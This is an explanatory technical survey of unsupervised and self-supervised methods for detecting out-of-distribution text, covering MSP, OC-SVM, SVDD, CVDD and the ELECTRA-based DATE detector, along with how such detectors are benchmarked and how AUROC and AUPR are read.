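# Detecting out-of-distribution text without labels: self-supervised and augmentation-based methods and their limits

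## What it means to detect unfamiliar text without labels

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs that come from a different source than a machine-learning model's training data. Text from the same source as the training data is called in-distribution (ID). Researchers also call ID texts "normal" or "inliers" and OOD texts "anomalies" or "outliers". The problem arises for almost any text classifier, because an ordinary classifier assigns one of its labels to whatever a user types.

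A support bot for personal finance might sort each message by intent, meaning what the customer wants done, such as checking a balance or moving money. If a customer types "how are my sports teams doing", no intent fits, but the classifier still returns one, possibly with high probability, and the bot gives an irrelevant answer or starts an action nobody asked for. Larson, Mahendran and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction*, collected queries of this kind and measured how well ordinary classifiers handle them. Their most accurate model found the right intent for 96.9% of the queries within its scope. When also trained on 100 out-of-scope queries, it recognised only 40.3% of new ones. Rejecting queries on which the model had low confidence caught 52.3%.

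More out-of-scope examples would help, and with 250 of them the same model reached 59.2%. But such examples are hard to collect. When Larson and colleagues asked crowd workers for out-of-scope queries, only about 69% of the results were out of scope, and no sample covers everything a user might say. Researchers are therefore interested in detectors that learn from ID text alone. A label-free detector also does without task labels (intents, topics, sentiments). Some applications need this kind of detector because they have no such labels. A system that summarises documents, for example, has plenty of text but no classes.

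### A score and a threshold

A detector consists of a function $s$ that gives each text a number, higher for stranger texts, and a threshold $\epsilon$. It accepts a text $x$ when $s(x) \le \epsilon$ and flags it as out-of-distribution (OOD) when $s(x) > \epsilon$. Xu, Ren and colleagues (2021) set the problem up this way in *Unsupervised Out-of-Domain Detection via Pre-trained Transformers*. They also assume that the designer knows nothing in advance about what the OOD text will look like, which makes the problem hard.

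The threshold therefore has to come from ID text. A common convention is to set $\epsilon$ so that 95% of ID inputs pass. For example, given 1,000 held-out customer messages, one sorts them by score and sets $\epsilon$ to the score of the 950th. The other 50 are accepted as false alarms. The number of outliers this threshold catches depends on $s$, so nearly all the research goes into designing $s$.

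The standard baseline takes $s$ from the classifier itself. A classifier with $K$ labels computes a raw score $h_k(x)$, called a logit, for each label, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p(k \mid x) = \frac{\exp(h_k(x))}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} \exp(h_j(x))}$$

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed using the maximum softmax probability (MSP) as a measure of familiarity. The anomaly score is its negative, $s(x) = -\max_k p(k \mid x)$.

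This number is misleading as a literal confidence because softmax compares the labels only with one another. Logits of 4, 1 and 0 give the top label 94%, and so do logits of −6, −9 and −10, although every label has much less support in the second case. Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and got a predicted probability of 91%. The number is still useful for ranking, because OOD inputs tend to get a lower maximum than ID inputs even when both are high. In one text experiment, they trained a classifier on 15 of 20 discussion groups and tested it on posts from the other five. MSP correctly ordered a random pair of one familiar and one unfamiliar post about 75% of the time.

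MSP requires no OOD examples. It does require task labels, since without them there is no classifier and no softmax to read.

### Three settings that share a name

A method described as "unsupervised" in a paper's title may still need labels, because the word is commonly used to mean only that the training data include no OOD examples. Zeng, He and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Discriminative Representations for Out-of-Domain Detection with Supervised Contrastive Learning*, define it this way and assume labelled ID data throughout. Their training loss requires intent labels, since it pulls the vectors of two queries together if the queries share an intent and pushes them apart if they do not. On the queries of Larson and colleagues, this loss raised the F1 score for OOD detection, which balances missed outliers against false alarms, from 66.2 to 68.0 with the same underlying model.

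"Self-supervised" can mislead in the same way. The term usually describes a pretext task, a training exercise whose answers come from the data itself, such as guessing a hidden word. Mekala, Samavedhi and colleagues (2023), in *SELFOOD*, apply it to a method that trains a classifier by ranking documents. Take a document $x_1$ with label $y_1$, say a sports article, and a document $x_2$ with some other label, say an arts article. The loss for the pair is

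$$\mathrm{SiLU}\big(p(y_1 \mid x_2) - p(y_1 \mid x_1)\big), \qquad \mathrm{SiLU}(z) = \frac{z}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

SiLU is a smooth approximation to the function that returns $z$ when $z$ is positive and zero otherwise. The loss is large when the classifier gives "sports" a higher probability on the arts article than on the sports article, and each training step lowers the arts article's sports probability. The hope is that a document belonging to none of the labels will then get a low probability for all of them. (They can't all go to zero, since they sum to one, so the best available outcome is a flat spread.)

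SELFOOD needs only in-distribution samples as supervision, as Mekala and colleagues say, but each of those samples is labeled. The New York Times articles in their experiments have 26 different labels. Trained on those articles, SELFOOD separated them perfectly from a set of short general-knowledge questions, while a plain classifier trained on the same labels ranked 97% of the article-question pairs correctly. Because both methods used labels, neither result should be compared directly with that of a detector trained without them, though the term "self-supervised" could easily lead a reader to do so.

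Other papers use "without labels" more strictly, to describe ID text that is clean but unlabelled. Xu and colleagues work in this setting, discarding the labels of their ID data before training. Ruff, Zemlyanskiy and colleagues, in *Self-Attentive, Multi-Context One-Class Classification for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection on Text*, train only on texts from a class they have declared normal. Manolache, Brad and Burceanu (2021), in *DATE*, use the same setup but call it "semi-supervised". That term is reasonable, because someone has to certify that the training texts are all normal, which is a kind of label.

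Manolache and colleagues use "unsupervised" only for training data with unmarked outliers mixed in. The share of outliers is called the contamination, and they vary it from 0% to 15%. Training on raw logs realistically involves some contamination. *TAD-Bench* (Cao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses only this setting. It has no separate clean training set and runs each detector on a whole collection in which roughly 3% of the texts are outliers.

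The contents of the training data describe a detection setting better than the term "without labels" does. In *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Detection in NLP*, Lang, Zheng and colleagues (2023) classify methods by whether OOD data and ID labels are available. They note that language research has rarely examined the case with neither. Their scheme does not separate clean training data from contaminated data, so for label-free detectors the contamination rate must be checked separately.

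### From text to vectors

Without a classifier, most detectors compare texts using vectors, which are lists of numbers. A language model first splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. BERT, a 2018 language model that learned from books and Wikipedia by predicting hidden words, splits "jailing" into "jail" and "ing". Its base version represents each token as a vector of 768 numbers and passes the vectors through 12 transformer layers. Each layer updates a token's vector using the vectors of the tokens around it, so "bank" has different final vectors in a sentence about loans and a sentence about rivers.

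To turn token vectors into one vector for the whole text, called an embedding, people usually either average the token vectors in some layer or take the vector of CLS, a special marker that BERT puts at the start of every input. Classifiers commonly use the CLS vector as a summary of the text. Newer models built to produce embeddings return a single vector directly, often a longer one. For example, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large returns 3,072 numbers per text.

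The embeddings of the ID texts form a cloud of points, and a new text is suspicious if its embedding lies away from the cloud. The k-nearest-neighbour score measures the distance from the new embedding to the closest few training embeddings. The local outlier factor compares the density of points around the new embedding with the density around its neighbours. A point can therefore count as an outlier at a moderate distance from a very tight group, even though the same distance would be normal within a loose group. Neither score uses labels. Cao and colleagues note that distance scores are generally weakened because distances discriminate less well as the number of dimensions grows, and text embeddings have hundreds or thousands. Other detectors, of which the one-class support vector machine is the best known, fit a single boundary to the whole cloud.

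### Making a test out of a labelled dataset

A label-free detector is trained without labels but needs them for testing, and ready-made collections of anomalous text are scarce. Researchers therefore take a classification dataset, hide its labels during training, and then use them to score the detector's predictions. The two main ways of doing this create quite different detection problems.

Papers that use AG News, a collection of news articles on four topics (world, sports, business, and science and technology), differ in which topics they treat as normal. The collection has 30,000 training articles per topic. Manolache and colleagues treat each topic in turn as normal and the rest as anomalous. For example, they train on sports articles only and count every test article from the other topics as an outlier. *ADBench* (2022) uses the same setup but reduces the anomalies to 5% of the data.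 *NLP-ADBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) instead treats "world" as anomalous and pools the other three topics as normal, with 3,780 anomalies among 98,207 articles. Two papers can therefore both report a result "on AG News" when one detector had to learn a single topic and the other had to learn three together without topic labels.

The same goes for 20 Newsgroups, a classic set of about 20,000 posts from 20 online discussion groups. Ruff and colleagues merge the groups into six broad subjects, such as computing and religion, and train on one subject at a time. *Text-ADBench* (2025) treats only "misc.forsale", where people advertise things for sale, as anomalous and all the other groups as normal.

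Both recipes use the class label to decide what counts as an outlier, and the label may not match what a reader would find odd. Li and colleagues give two AG News articles as representative anomalies, one about United States stocks opening higher and the other about the prospects for Indian shares. Most people would file both under business, one of the normal topics, so a detector is arguably correct to accept them as normal.

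Near-OOD text resembles the normal data in style and domain, as held-out classes from the same dataset do. Far-OOD text comes from a different dataset. Xu and colleagues build a far-OOD test around the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), a set of sentences from film reviews. They train on its sentences without the sentiment labels and draw 500 outliers from each of four other datasets, including newsgroup posts and image captions. A caption such as "A trailer drives down a red brick road" is not hard to tell from a film review, so high scores on this test may partly reflect how different the outliers are.

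CLINC150, a dataset of queries collected by Larson and colleagues, requires no relabelling. It has 22,500 queries covering 150 intents in ten domains such as banking, travel and cooking, plus 1,200 queries that fit none of the intents. The same crowdsourcing process produced both kinds, so the outliers match the inliers in style and often in topic. Larson and colleagues object to the held-out-class recipe because its outliers come from a few coherent classes that differ substantially from the normal ones, unlike the out-of-scope queries that real users send. For a label-free test, Xu and colleagues drop the intent labels, train on the 15,000 in-scope training queries, then try to separate 4,500 new in-scope queries from 1,000 out-of-scope ones.

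### Reading the scores: AUROC and AUPR

Most papers report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). The curve plots the share of outliers caught against the share of inliers wrongly flagged as the threshold moves. Hendrycks and Gimpel also describe the area as the probability that a random outlier gets a higher anomaly score than a random inlier. Random scoring gives an AUROC of 50%, and perfect separation gives 100%.

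Suppose three outliers score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and four inliers score 0.7, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. That makes 12 pairs of one outlier and one inlier. The outlier at 0.9 scores higher than all four inliers, the one at 0.6 scores higher than three, and the one at 0.3 scores higher than two. The outlier has the higher score in nine of the 12 pairs, so the AUROC is 75%.

This calculation uses no threshold, which is convenient for comparing detectors but less so for deploying one. In the example, a threshold that accepts all four inliers must be set at 0.7, where it catches one of the three outliers. Some papers therefore also report FPR@95, the share of OOD texts accepted as ID when the threshold keeps 95% of ID texts.

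AUROC also doesn't depend on how rare outliers are. If we replace each of the four inliers with ten copies, there are 40 inliers and three outliers. The number of correctly ranked pairs goes from 9 of 12 to 90 of 120, so the AUROC is still 75%. But someone who checks the flagged texts from the top now meets ten inliers at 0.7 before the second outlier, and ten more before the third. These extra inliers lower precision, the share of flagged texts that are outliers. The area under the precision-recall curve, AUPR, reflects this because it tracks precision as the threshold drops and recall, the share of outliers found, rises. Computed as the average of the precision at each outlier, AUPR falls from 76% to 43%.

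AUPR depends on the mix of ID and outlier texts, so it means little without the AUPR of random guessing, which is roughly the positive class's share of the texts. It also depends on which class a paper treats as positive. When Hendrycks and Gimpel trained a classifier on six subjects of Reuters news and used two more as outliers, MSP had an AUROC of 92%. Its AUPR was 100% with ID texts as the positive class, compared with 95% for guessing, and 56% with outliers as the positive class, compared with 4.5% for guessing.

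## One-class boundaries and context vectors: OC-SVM, SVDD and CVDD

The one-class support vector machine (OC-SVM) fits a boundary to normal data alone. In *Estimating the Support of a High-Dimensional Distribution*, Platt, Schölkopf and colleagues aimed to find a simple region where the probability of a new point from the same source falling outside is at most $\nu$, a value between 0 and 1 that the user sets in advance.

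### Planes and spheres

Let $x_1, \dots, x_n$ be the training texts and $\varphi(x)$ the vector that represents text $x$. OC-SVM looks for a plane with most of the training vectors on one side and the origin, which stands in for the missing outliers, on the other:

$$\min_{w,\,\rho,\,\xi}\ \tfrac{1}{2}\|w\|^2 - \rho + \frac{1}{\nu n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\xi_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad w\cdot\varphi(x_i) \ge \rho - \xi_i,\quad \xi_i \ge 0$$

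The vector $w$ sets the plane's orientation, and the offset $\rho$ sets how far along $w$ the plane lies. The slack $\xi_i$ is zero for a text on the correct side of the plane, the side away from the origin, and otherwise measures how far $w\cdot\varphi(x_i)$ falls below $\rho$. Minimizing the first two terms moves the plane away from the origin, towards the data, and the third term penalizes each text left on the origin's side. The anomaly score is $s(x) = \rho - w\cdot\varphi(x)$, which is positive outside the boundary.

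The parameter $\nu$ limits the share of training texts that lie outside the boundary. For example, with 1,000 training texts and $\nu = 0.05$, $\nu n = 50$. If 60 texts lay outside, lowering $\rho$ by a tiny amount $\delta$ would raise the second term by $\delta$, but it would also reduce 60 slacks by $\delta$ each and so lower the third term by $60\delta/50$. The total would fall, so the solution could not be optimal. The same argument works for any number above 50, so the best plane leaves at most 5% of the training texts outside. For new texts, the limit holds only approximately, and only if they come from the same source as the training texts.

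Support vector data description (SVDD) encloses the data in a sphere instead. Chang, Lee and Lin, in *A Revisit to Support Vector Data Description*, give the objective as

$$\min_{R,\,a,\,\xi}\ R^2 + C\sum_{i=1}^{n}\xi_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\varphi(x_i) - a\|^2 \le R^2 + \xi_i,\quad \xi_i \ge 0$$

where $a$ is the centre, $R$ the radius and $C$ the price of leaving a text outside. Enlarging $R^2$ by $\delta$ costs $\delta$ and saves $C\delta$ for each text outside, so at most $1/C$ texts can stay there, and setting $C = 1/(\nu n)$ gives the same limit as before. The extremes follow from the same arithmetic. Chang and colleagues prove that for $C$ above 1 the sphere encloses every training text. Below $1/n$ the radius shrinks to zero, and the detector flags anything that does not sit exactly on the centre. Some users of their software had run into trouble with such values of $C$.

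OC-SVM and SVDD are often equivalent. If all the vectors have length one, then $\|\varphi(x)-a\|^2 = 1 + \|a\|^2 - 2\,a\cdot\varphi(x)$, so being close to the centre is the same as having a large dot product with it. Both methods need only the dot products between the texts' vectors, which a kernel function computes. These vectors have length one if the kernel is Gaussian or returns the cosine of two embeddings. *Critical Review for One-class Classification* (Hayashi, Cimr and colleagues, 2024) also notes the equivalence for the Gaussian kernel.

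### From word counts to learned features

Neither objective specifies how to turn a text into a vector, and this choice matters a great deal for documents. In *One-Class SVMs for Document Classification*, Manevitz and Yousef (2001) applied OC-SVM to Reuters news articles using several word-based vectors. These included binary vectors, which record only whether a word occurs, and tf-idf vectors, which give more weight to words that are frequent in the article but rare in the collection. OC-SVM did better than one-class versions of nearest neighbour, naive Bayes and a prototype method, and about as well as a small neural network that compresses its input through a bottleneck. But its results depended on the representation and the kernel in ways that Manevitz and Yousef could not explain, and they considered the network more robust. In their later paper, *One-class document classification via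 Neural Networks* (2007), a simple network appeared to outperform OC-SVM.

Wu et al. (2004), in *Document Representation for One-Class SVM*, blamed the standard word weights for these weak results. With modified weights, an OC-SVM trained on a small portion of the positive examples reached, in the best case, 95% of the performance of a two-class SVM trained on the whole labelled dataset.

Deep SVDD, which Lukas Ruff and others proposed in 2018, learns the representation along with the sphere. *Anomaly-Injected Deep Support Vector Data Description for Text Outlier Detection* (2021) presents methods of this kind as a response to SVDD's difficulty with complex unstructured data when nobody has engineered good features. In its simplest form, a neural network $\varphi(x; W)$ with weights $W$ maps each input to a vector, and training lowers the average squared distance to a fixed centre $c$:

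$$\min_{W}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\|\varphi(x_i; W) - c\|^2 + \frac{\lambda}{2}\|W\|^2$$

The second term discourages large weights. The anomaly score is the distance to $c$. A network can reach a distance of zero by mapping every input to $c$, outliers included, which makes the score useless. Deep SVDD also takes its features from an autoencoder, a network trained to reconstruct its input. Hayashi and colleagues argue that features good for reconstruction are not much help in telling classes apart.

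### How CVDD represents and scores a text

Ruff and colleagues designed Context Vector Data Description (CVDD) for text. It starts from pretrained 300-dimensional word vectors, either GloVe or fastText. Unlike BERT, these give a word the same vector wherever it appears. A film review may contain praise, a plot summary and the names of actors, and a single average of its word vectors blends them. CVDD instead computes $r$ different weighted averages, each meant to pick out one theme.

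Put the vectors of a text's $\ell$ words side by side as the columns of a matrix $H$. CVDD computes

$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\big(\tanh(H^{\top}W_1)\,W_2\big), \qquad m_k = H a_k$$

$W_1$ and $W_2$ are learned matrices with 300 × 150 and 150 × $r$ entries. Tanh maps each number to between −1 and 1, and the softmax runs over the words of the text, so each column $a_k$ of $A$ holds $\ell$ positive weights that sum to one. Each column is the output of one "attention head", and $m_k$ is the average of the word vectors weighted by $a_k$. For example, one head might give large weights to words of praise such as "superb" and small weights to words such as "the".

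Each head has a learned partner, the context vector $c_k$, which represents its theme. CVDD measures how far a text is from a theme by the cosine distance, which ignores length and runs from 0 for vectors pointing the same way to 1 for opposite ones:

$$d(c_k, m_k) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(1 - \cos(c_k, m_k)\big)$$

Training adjusts the heads and the contexts together to minimise

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{k=1}^{r}\sigma_k^{(i)}\,d\big(c_k, m_k^{(i)}\big) + \lambda\,\|C^{\top}C - I\|_F^2$$

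where the superscript $(i)$ marks quantities for training text $i$, $C$ is the matrix with the context vectors as columns, and $I$ is the identity matrix. The second term adds up the squared entries of $C^{\top}C - I$. It is zero when the contexts have length one and are at right angles to one another, so it keeps the heads from all learning the same theme. Ruff and colleagues set its weight $\lambda$ to 1 or 10, with similar results.

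The weights $\sigma_k$ determine how much each context counts for a given text:

$$\sigma_k = \frac{\exp(-\alpha\,d(c_k,m_k))}{\sum_{j=1}^{r}\exp(-\alpha\,d(c_j,m_j))}$$

At $\alpha = 0$ all contexts count equally, and for very large $\alpha$ only the nearest one does. Ruff and colleagues avoid starting with the nearest context alone, because training could get stuck with whichever contexts happened to be close at the beginning. They either keep $\alpha$ at zero or raise it in steps to 0.1, and report similar results for both. This is unsurprising because distances lie between 0 and 1, so at $\alpha = 0.1$ one context can outweigh another by a factor of at most $e^{0.1}$, about 1.11, and in practice every text still has to be near every context.

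CVDD is less prone than Deep SVDD to collapse because the word vectors stay fixed and each $m_k$ must be an average of the text's word vectors. The heads can produce the same vector for every text only if all the texts share a word, such as one in a standard greeting. Designers can remove such boilerplate before training. With fixed word vectors, word order doesn't affect the score, so "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" get the same one. Ruff and colleagues also tried BERT's vectors, which depend on order, but saw no improvement large enough to justify the extra computation.

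The anomaly score of a new text is the plain average of its distances to the contexts:

$$s(x) = \frac{1}{r}\sum_{k=1}^{r} d(c_k, m_k)$$

### A small example with two contexts

Suppose a detector trained on film reviews uses vectors with three dimensions instead of 300 and has two contexts, $c_1 = (1,0,0)$ for words of judgement and $c_2 = (0,1,0)$ for words about the story. The text "awful plot" has one word of each kind, with vectors $(1,0,0)$ and $(0,1,0)$. The first head puts 0.9 of its weight on "awful" and 0.1 on "plot", so $m_1 = (0.9, 0.1, 0)$. Its cosine with $c_1$ is 0.994 and its distance is 0.003. The second head puts 0.2 on "awful" and 0.8 on "plot", which gives a distance of 0.015 from $c_2$. The score is the average of the two distances, 0.009, so the text looks very normal. If both words in "interest rates" have the vector $(0,0,1)$, both cosines are 0, so both distances and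 the score are 0.5.

The method has trouble with a review that has only one of the themes. Let both words of "truly awful" have the vector $(1,0,0)$. The distance to $c_1$ is 0, but the second head has no story word to attend to, so the distance to $c_2$ is 0.5 and the score is 0.25. Suppose both words of "dusty novel", a remark about a book, have a cosine of 0.5 with each context. Both distances are then 0.25, and so is the score, so the detector cannot separate a genuine review from a text that is only vaguely related to both themes. Scoring by the nearest context would separate them, with 0 for the review and 0.25 for the remark.

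### Results on Reuters and 20 Newsgroups

Ruff and colleagues tested CVDD on seven topics of Reuters news and the six broad subjects of 20 Newsgroups, treating one class at a time as normal and using 3, 5 or 10 contexts. They compared it with OC-SVMs that used a cosine kernel on three simpler text vectors: the mean of the word vectors, a mean weighted by tf-idf, and the maximum in each dimension. The comparison gives OC-SVM a small advantage, because they reported each OC-SVM's best result over four values of $\nu$ but averaged CVDD's results over its settings for $\lambda$ and $\alpha$.

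On Reuters, the best CVDD configuration beat the best OC-SVM on five of the seven topics, though on two of them by only 0.3 points. On crude oil news, for example, CVDD's AUROC was 97.3% against 93.3% for OC-SVM. OC-SVM won clearly on currency news, with 88.6% against 82.8%. On 20 Newsgroups, OC-SVM won on almost every subject. The table gives the best AUROC for each subject across both kinds of word vector and, for CVDD, all three numbers of contexts. The last column is discussed separately below.

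| Normal subject | OC-SVM | CVDD, average of contexts | CVDD, best single context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing | 82.0 | 74.0 | 88.2 |
| Recreation | 75.6 | 60.6 | 85.1 |
| Science | 64.2 | 58.2 | 64.4 |
| Miscellaneous | 63.1 | 75.7 | 83.9 |
| Politics | 76.1 | 71.5 | 82.8 |
| Religion | 79.2 | 78.1 | 89.3 |

OC-SVM was as sensitive to the text representation as Manevitz and Yousef had found. With GloVe vectors and computing as the normal subject, using the maximum of the word vectors instead of their mean lowered AUROC from 82.0% to 54.5%, close to chance. Weighting by tf-idf raised AUROC on five of the six newsgroup subjects but lowered it on six of the seven Reuters topics, with a 16-point drop for news about company acquisitions.

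CVDD's contexts help explain its weak averages. To see what a context had learned, Ruff and colleagues took the test texts closest to it and listed the words with the most attention. In a model trained on computing posts with three contexts, one list contained "windows", "software" and "disk", another "help", "thanks" and "appreciated", and the third "use", "using" and "used". People write about using things and ask for help in every newsgroup, so the last two contexts are weak evidence of whether a post is about computing, yet they make up two thirds of the score. The religion model had one context for "god", "christ" and "faith", and two for general words such as "example" and "one".

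Ruff and colleagues also trained a model with ten contexts on 25,000 film reviews. Without any sentiment labels, it learned one context for praise ("great", "excellent"), another for criticism ("awful", "stupid"), and others for storytelling and for people's names. The most anomalous review in the test set repeated one phrase many times. The experiment illustrates what the model learns, but it can't measure how well the model detects outliers because none were marked.

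The last column of the table shows how much the scores could improve with only the most useful context, by 14 points for computing and 24 for recreation. But Ruff and colleagues found the best context by computing an AUROC for each one, which requires knowing which test texts are outliers, and a label-free detector doesn't have that information. Manolache and colleagues left these figures out when they compared CVDD with their own method. Ruff and colleagues present them only as an illustration of potential, and suggest that a user could choose contexts by reading the word lists. That seems feasible for computing, where the best context's list included "windows" and "software". It would still be a form of human supervision, and they did not test how well people choose.

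The original experiments give some reason to doubt that CVDD suits normal data with several topics better than a single sphere does, even though it was built to represent several themes. CVDD's average beat OC-SVM on only one newsgroup subject, miscellaneous, which consists of a single group, misc.forsale. The other five subjects each merge three to five groups. With fastText vectors, going from three contexts to ten lowered the AUROC on all six subjects, including the broader ones. Six subjects are too few to settle the question, and they differ in size and style as well as breadth. Pooling unrelated topics, such as sports and business news, is a harder test, because most articles then belong to one topic and contain little that matches the contexts of the others. As with "truly awful", averaging would raise an article's anomaly score for every theme it lacks.

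## Replaced words as a training signal: DATE

OC-SVM and CVDD score a text by its distance from the normal data. Another group of detectors trains a neural network on a task built from normal data, such as finding words that have been replaced. A new input counts as anomalous if the network does the task badly on it. Researchers first developed these detectors for images.

### Naming the transformation of an image

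Golan and El-Yaniv (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection Using Geometric Transformations*, trained a network on images of one normal class, such as dogs. They transformed every training image in 72 ways, combining a flip or no flip with one of nine shifts and one of four rotations, and trained the network to identify which transformation had been applied. A new image's score is the average probability that the network assigns to the correct transformation across all 72 versions of the image.

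A network trained on dogs can learn to recognise an upside-down picture from where heads and legs usually go. A picture of a truck lacks those cues, so the network's prediction of its orientation tends to be less confident. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, a slightly more elaborate version of the score averaged 86.0% AUROC, compared with 64.8% for Deep SVDD.

The training task has to suit the normal class. In one test, Golan and El-Yaniv used handwritten 8s as normal and 3s as anomalies, and the network only had to tell whether an image was flipped. A flipped 8 still looks like an 8, so the network learned little and the AUROC was 64.6%. The AUROC rose to 95.7% with 3s as normal and 8s as anomalies, and to 91.9% with 8s as normal but a sideways shift instead of a flip. The method also had trouble with normal classes whose members vary a lot. On a harder set of photographs,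 it reached only 59.1% for household electrical devices and 58.0% for invertebrates other than insects.

### Inlier priority

Golan and El-Yaniv train their network only on normal images. If the training data also included outliers, the network might learn to perform its training task on them too. Wang, Zeng and colleagues argue in *Effective End-to-end Unsupervised Outlier Detection via Inlier Priority of Discriminative Network* that it would still learn the inliers better, an effect they call inlier priority. Their method, E3Outlier, uses 111 image transformations.

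Part of the argument is simple counting. *Unleashing the Potential of Unsupervised Deep Outlier Detection through Automated Training Stopping* (2023) splits the average training loss into

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{n_{\text{in}}}{n}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{in}} + \frac{n_{\text{out}}}{n}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{out}}$$

where $n_{\text{in}}$ and $n_{\text{out}}$ are the numbers of inliers and outliers, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{in}}$ and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{out}}$ are their average losses. With 10% outliers, a given reduction in the inliers' average loss lowers the total nine times as much as the same reduction for the outliers. Training therefore favours changes that help the inliers.

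For each image, Wang and colleagues also calculated which change to the network's weights would reduce that image's loss fastest, then measured how far the actual training step went in that direction. The steps helped inliers and outliers about equally at first, but helped inliers more as training continued.

The meta-reviewer for NeurIPS 2019, which published the paper, was unimpressed by the theoretical part, calling it "quite obvious" that a larger group has a larger influence on training and pointing out that the same should hold for autoencoders. Wang and colleagues accept that autoencoders have some inlier priority but expect it to be weak. An autoencoder has to reproduce the pixels of each image, and these differ greatly even between two horses, so the inliers do not all change the weights in the same direction. This also seems to me the right way to read the counting argument, since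 being in the majority helps only if its members have something in common.

On CIFAR-10 with 10% outliers in the training data, E3Outlier had an AUROC of 83.5%, while none of the autoencoder-based methods exceeded 56.1%. The meta-reviewer questioned this comparison because E3Outlier used a larger, more modern network. But when Wang and colleagues gave features from the same trained network to a standard outlier detector, the AUROC was only 64.0%, so the network's size can't account for the whole gain. With 20% outliers, E3Outlier's AUROC fell to 79.3%.

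Wang and colleagues compared three ways of scoring an image. The pseudo-label score is the average probability of the right answer, as in Golan and El-Yaniv's simple version. The maximum-probability score uses the answer with the highest probability, right or wrong, and the negative-entropy score measures how concentrated the probabilities are across all answers. Negative entropy did best on images and the pseudo-label score did worst, though the differences were at most 2.3 points. Wang and colleagues attribute this to ambiguous cases such as the flipped 8, where even a well-trained network can't determine the right answer.

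### ELECTRA and replaced token detection

Replacing words can provide a training signal for text, which has no obvious equivalent of image rotation. *ELECTRA* (Clark, Luong and colleagues, 2020) used replacement to train a general-purpose language model with less compute than BERT. BERT learns by predicting hidden tokens, usually 15% of a text, so it gets a training signal at only those positions.

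ELECTRA uses two networks. The generator is a small BERT-like model that fills in the hidden tokens with plausible guesses. The discriminator reads the completed text and decides for every token whether it is original or replaced, a task called replaced token detection (RTD). If the generator happens to guess the original token, that token counts as original. The two networks train together on the loss

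$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MLM}} + 50\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{RTD}}$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{MLM}}$ penalises the generator for giving the hidden tokens a low probability, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{RTD}}$ penalises the discriminator for misjudging tokens. The generator does not try to fool the discriminator, and after training one throws it away.

Learning from every token accounts for most of ELECTRA's advantage. On GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, ELECTRA scored 85.0 and a comparable BERT model scored 82.2. When Clark and colleagues computed the discriminator's loss only at the 15% of positions that had been hidden, ELECTRA's score fell to 82.4. They found that generators a quarter to half the size of the discriminator worked best. They suspect that a stronger generator makes the task too hard.

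### How DATE trains and scores

DATE, short for "Detecting Anomalies in Text using ELECTRA", combines RTD with naming the transformation, adapted to text. Before training, Manolache and colleagues draw $K$ random mask patterns and keep them fixed. Each pattern has a one at every position where DATE will replace the token and a zero everywhere else. They use 50 patterns for AG News, each covering half of the positions, and 25 for 20 Newsgroups, each covering a quarter.

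The example in the DATE paper is the text "bank hikes prices before election" with the pattern (0, 0, 1, 0, 1), which masks "prices" and "election". A generator might fill the gaps to give "bank hikes fees before referendum". The final version of DATE has no learned generator and draws the new words at random from the whole vocabulary, so the result could just as well be "bank hikes violin before seventeen".

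The discriminator is a small transformer with four layers and two outputs, called heads. For each token, the RTD head gives the probability that it is original. In the example, the correct answers are original, original, replaced, original, replaced. The other head performs replaced mask detection (RMD), which means naming the pattern that produced the text. It computes a score $o_k$ for each pattern from the CLS vector and turns the scores into probabilities with a softmax:

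$$P(\text{pattern } k \mid \tilde{x}) = \frac{\exp(o_k)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}\exp(o_j)}$$

where $\tilde{x}$ is the altered text. The patterns play the role of Golan and El-Yaniv's 72 image transformations. The full loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DATE}} = 100\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{RMD}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{MLM}} + 50\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{RTD}}$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{RMD}}$ is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct pattern. With random replacements there is no generator to train, so the middle term drops out.

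A direct copy of the image score would apply every pattern to a new text and run the network $K$ times. DATE instead runs the discriminator once, on the unaltered text, and averages the RTD head's probabilities:

$$\mathrm{PL}(x) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} P(\text{token } i \text{ is original} \mid x)$$

Here $T$ is the number of tokens. A low $\mathrm{PL}(x)$ indicates an outlier, so the anomaly score is $s(x) = 1 - \mathrm{PL}(x)$. The RMD head affects how the network trains but is not used to compute this score.

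Suppose one detector has trained on business news and another on sports news, and both read "bank hikes prices before election". With invented probabilities, the scores might come out like this:

| Detector | bank | hikes | prices | before | election | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on business | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.93 |
| Trained on sports | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.94 | 0.73 | 0.73 |

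The anomaly scores are 0.07 and 0.27. Neither text contains a replaced word, but the sports detector gives "bank" and "prices" higher probabilities of being replacements because they are rare in the normal texts it was trained on. The word "before" is common in both kinds of news and contributes almost nothing to the difference.

The separate probabilities also let a user see which words made a text look strange. When Manolache and colleagues gave a sports detector an article about a jailed Hong Kong democrat, it flagged the political words. But averaging the probabilities can hide a few odd words. If three words in a 100-word text have a probability of 0.05 and the others 0.95, the mean is 0.92, only slightly below the 0.95 of a text with no odd words.

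### Training from scratch

DATE starts with random weights and is trained only on the normal texts. Manolache and colleagues avoid pretraining because it would bring in "unwanted prior knowledge about the outliers". A model pretrained on millions of sports and business articles might treat every word of a business article as natural, even after further training on sports, so its probabilities would be high for both kinds of article.

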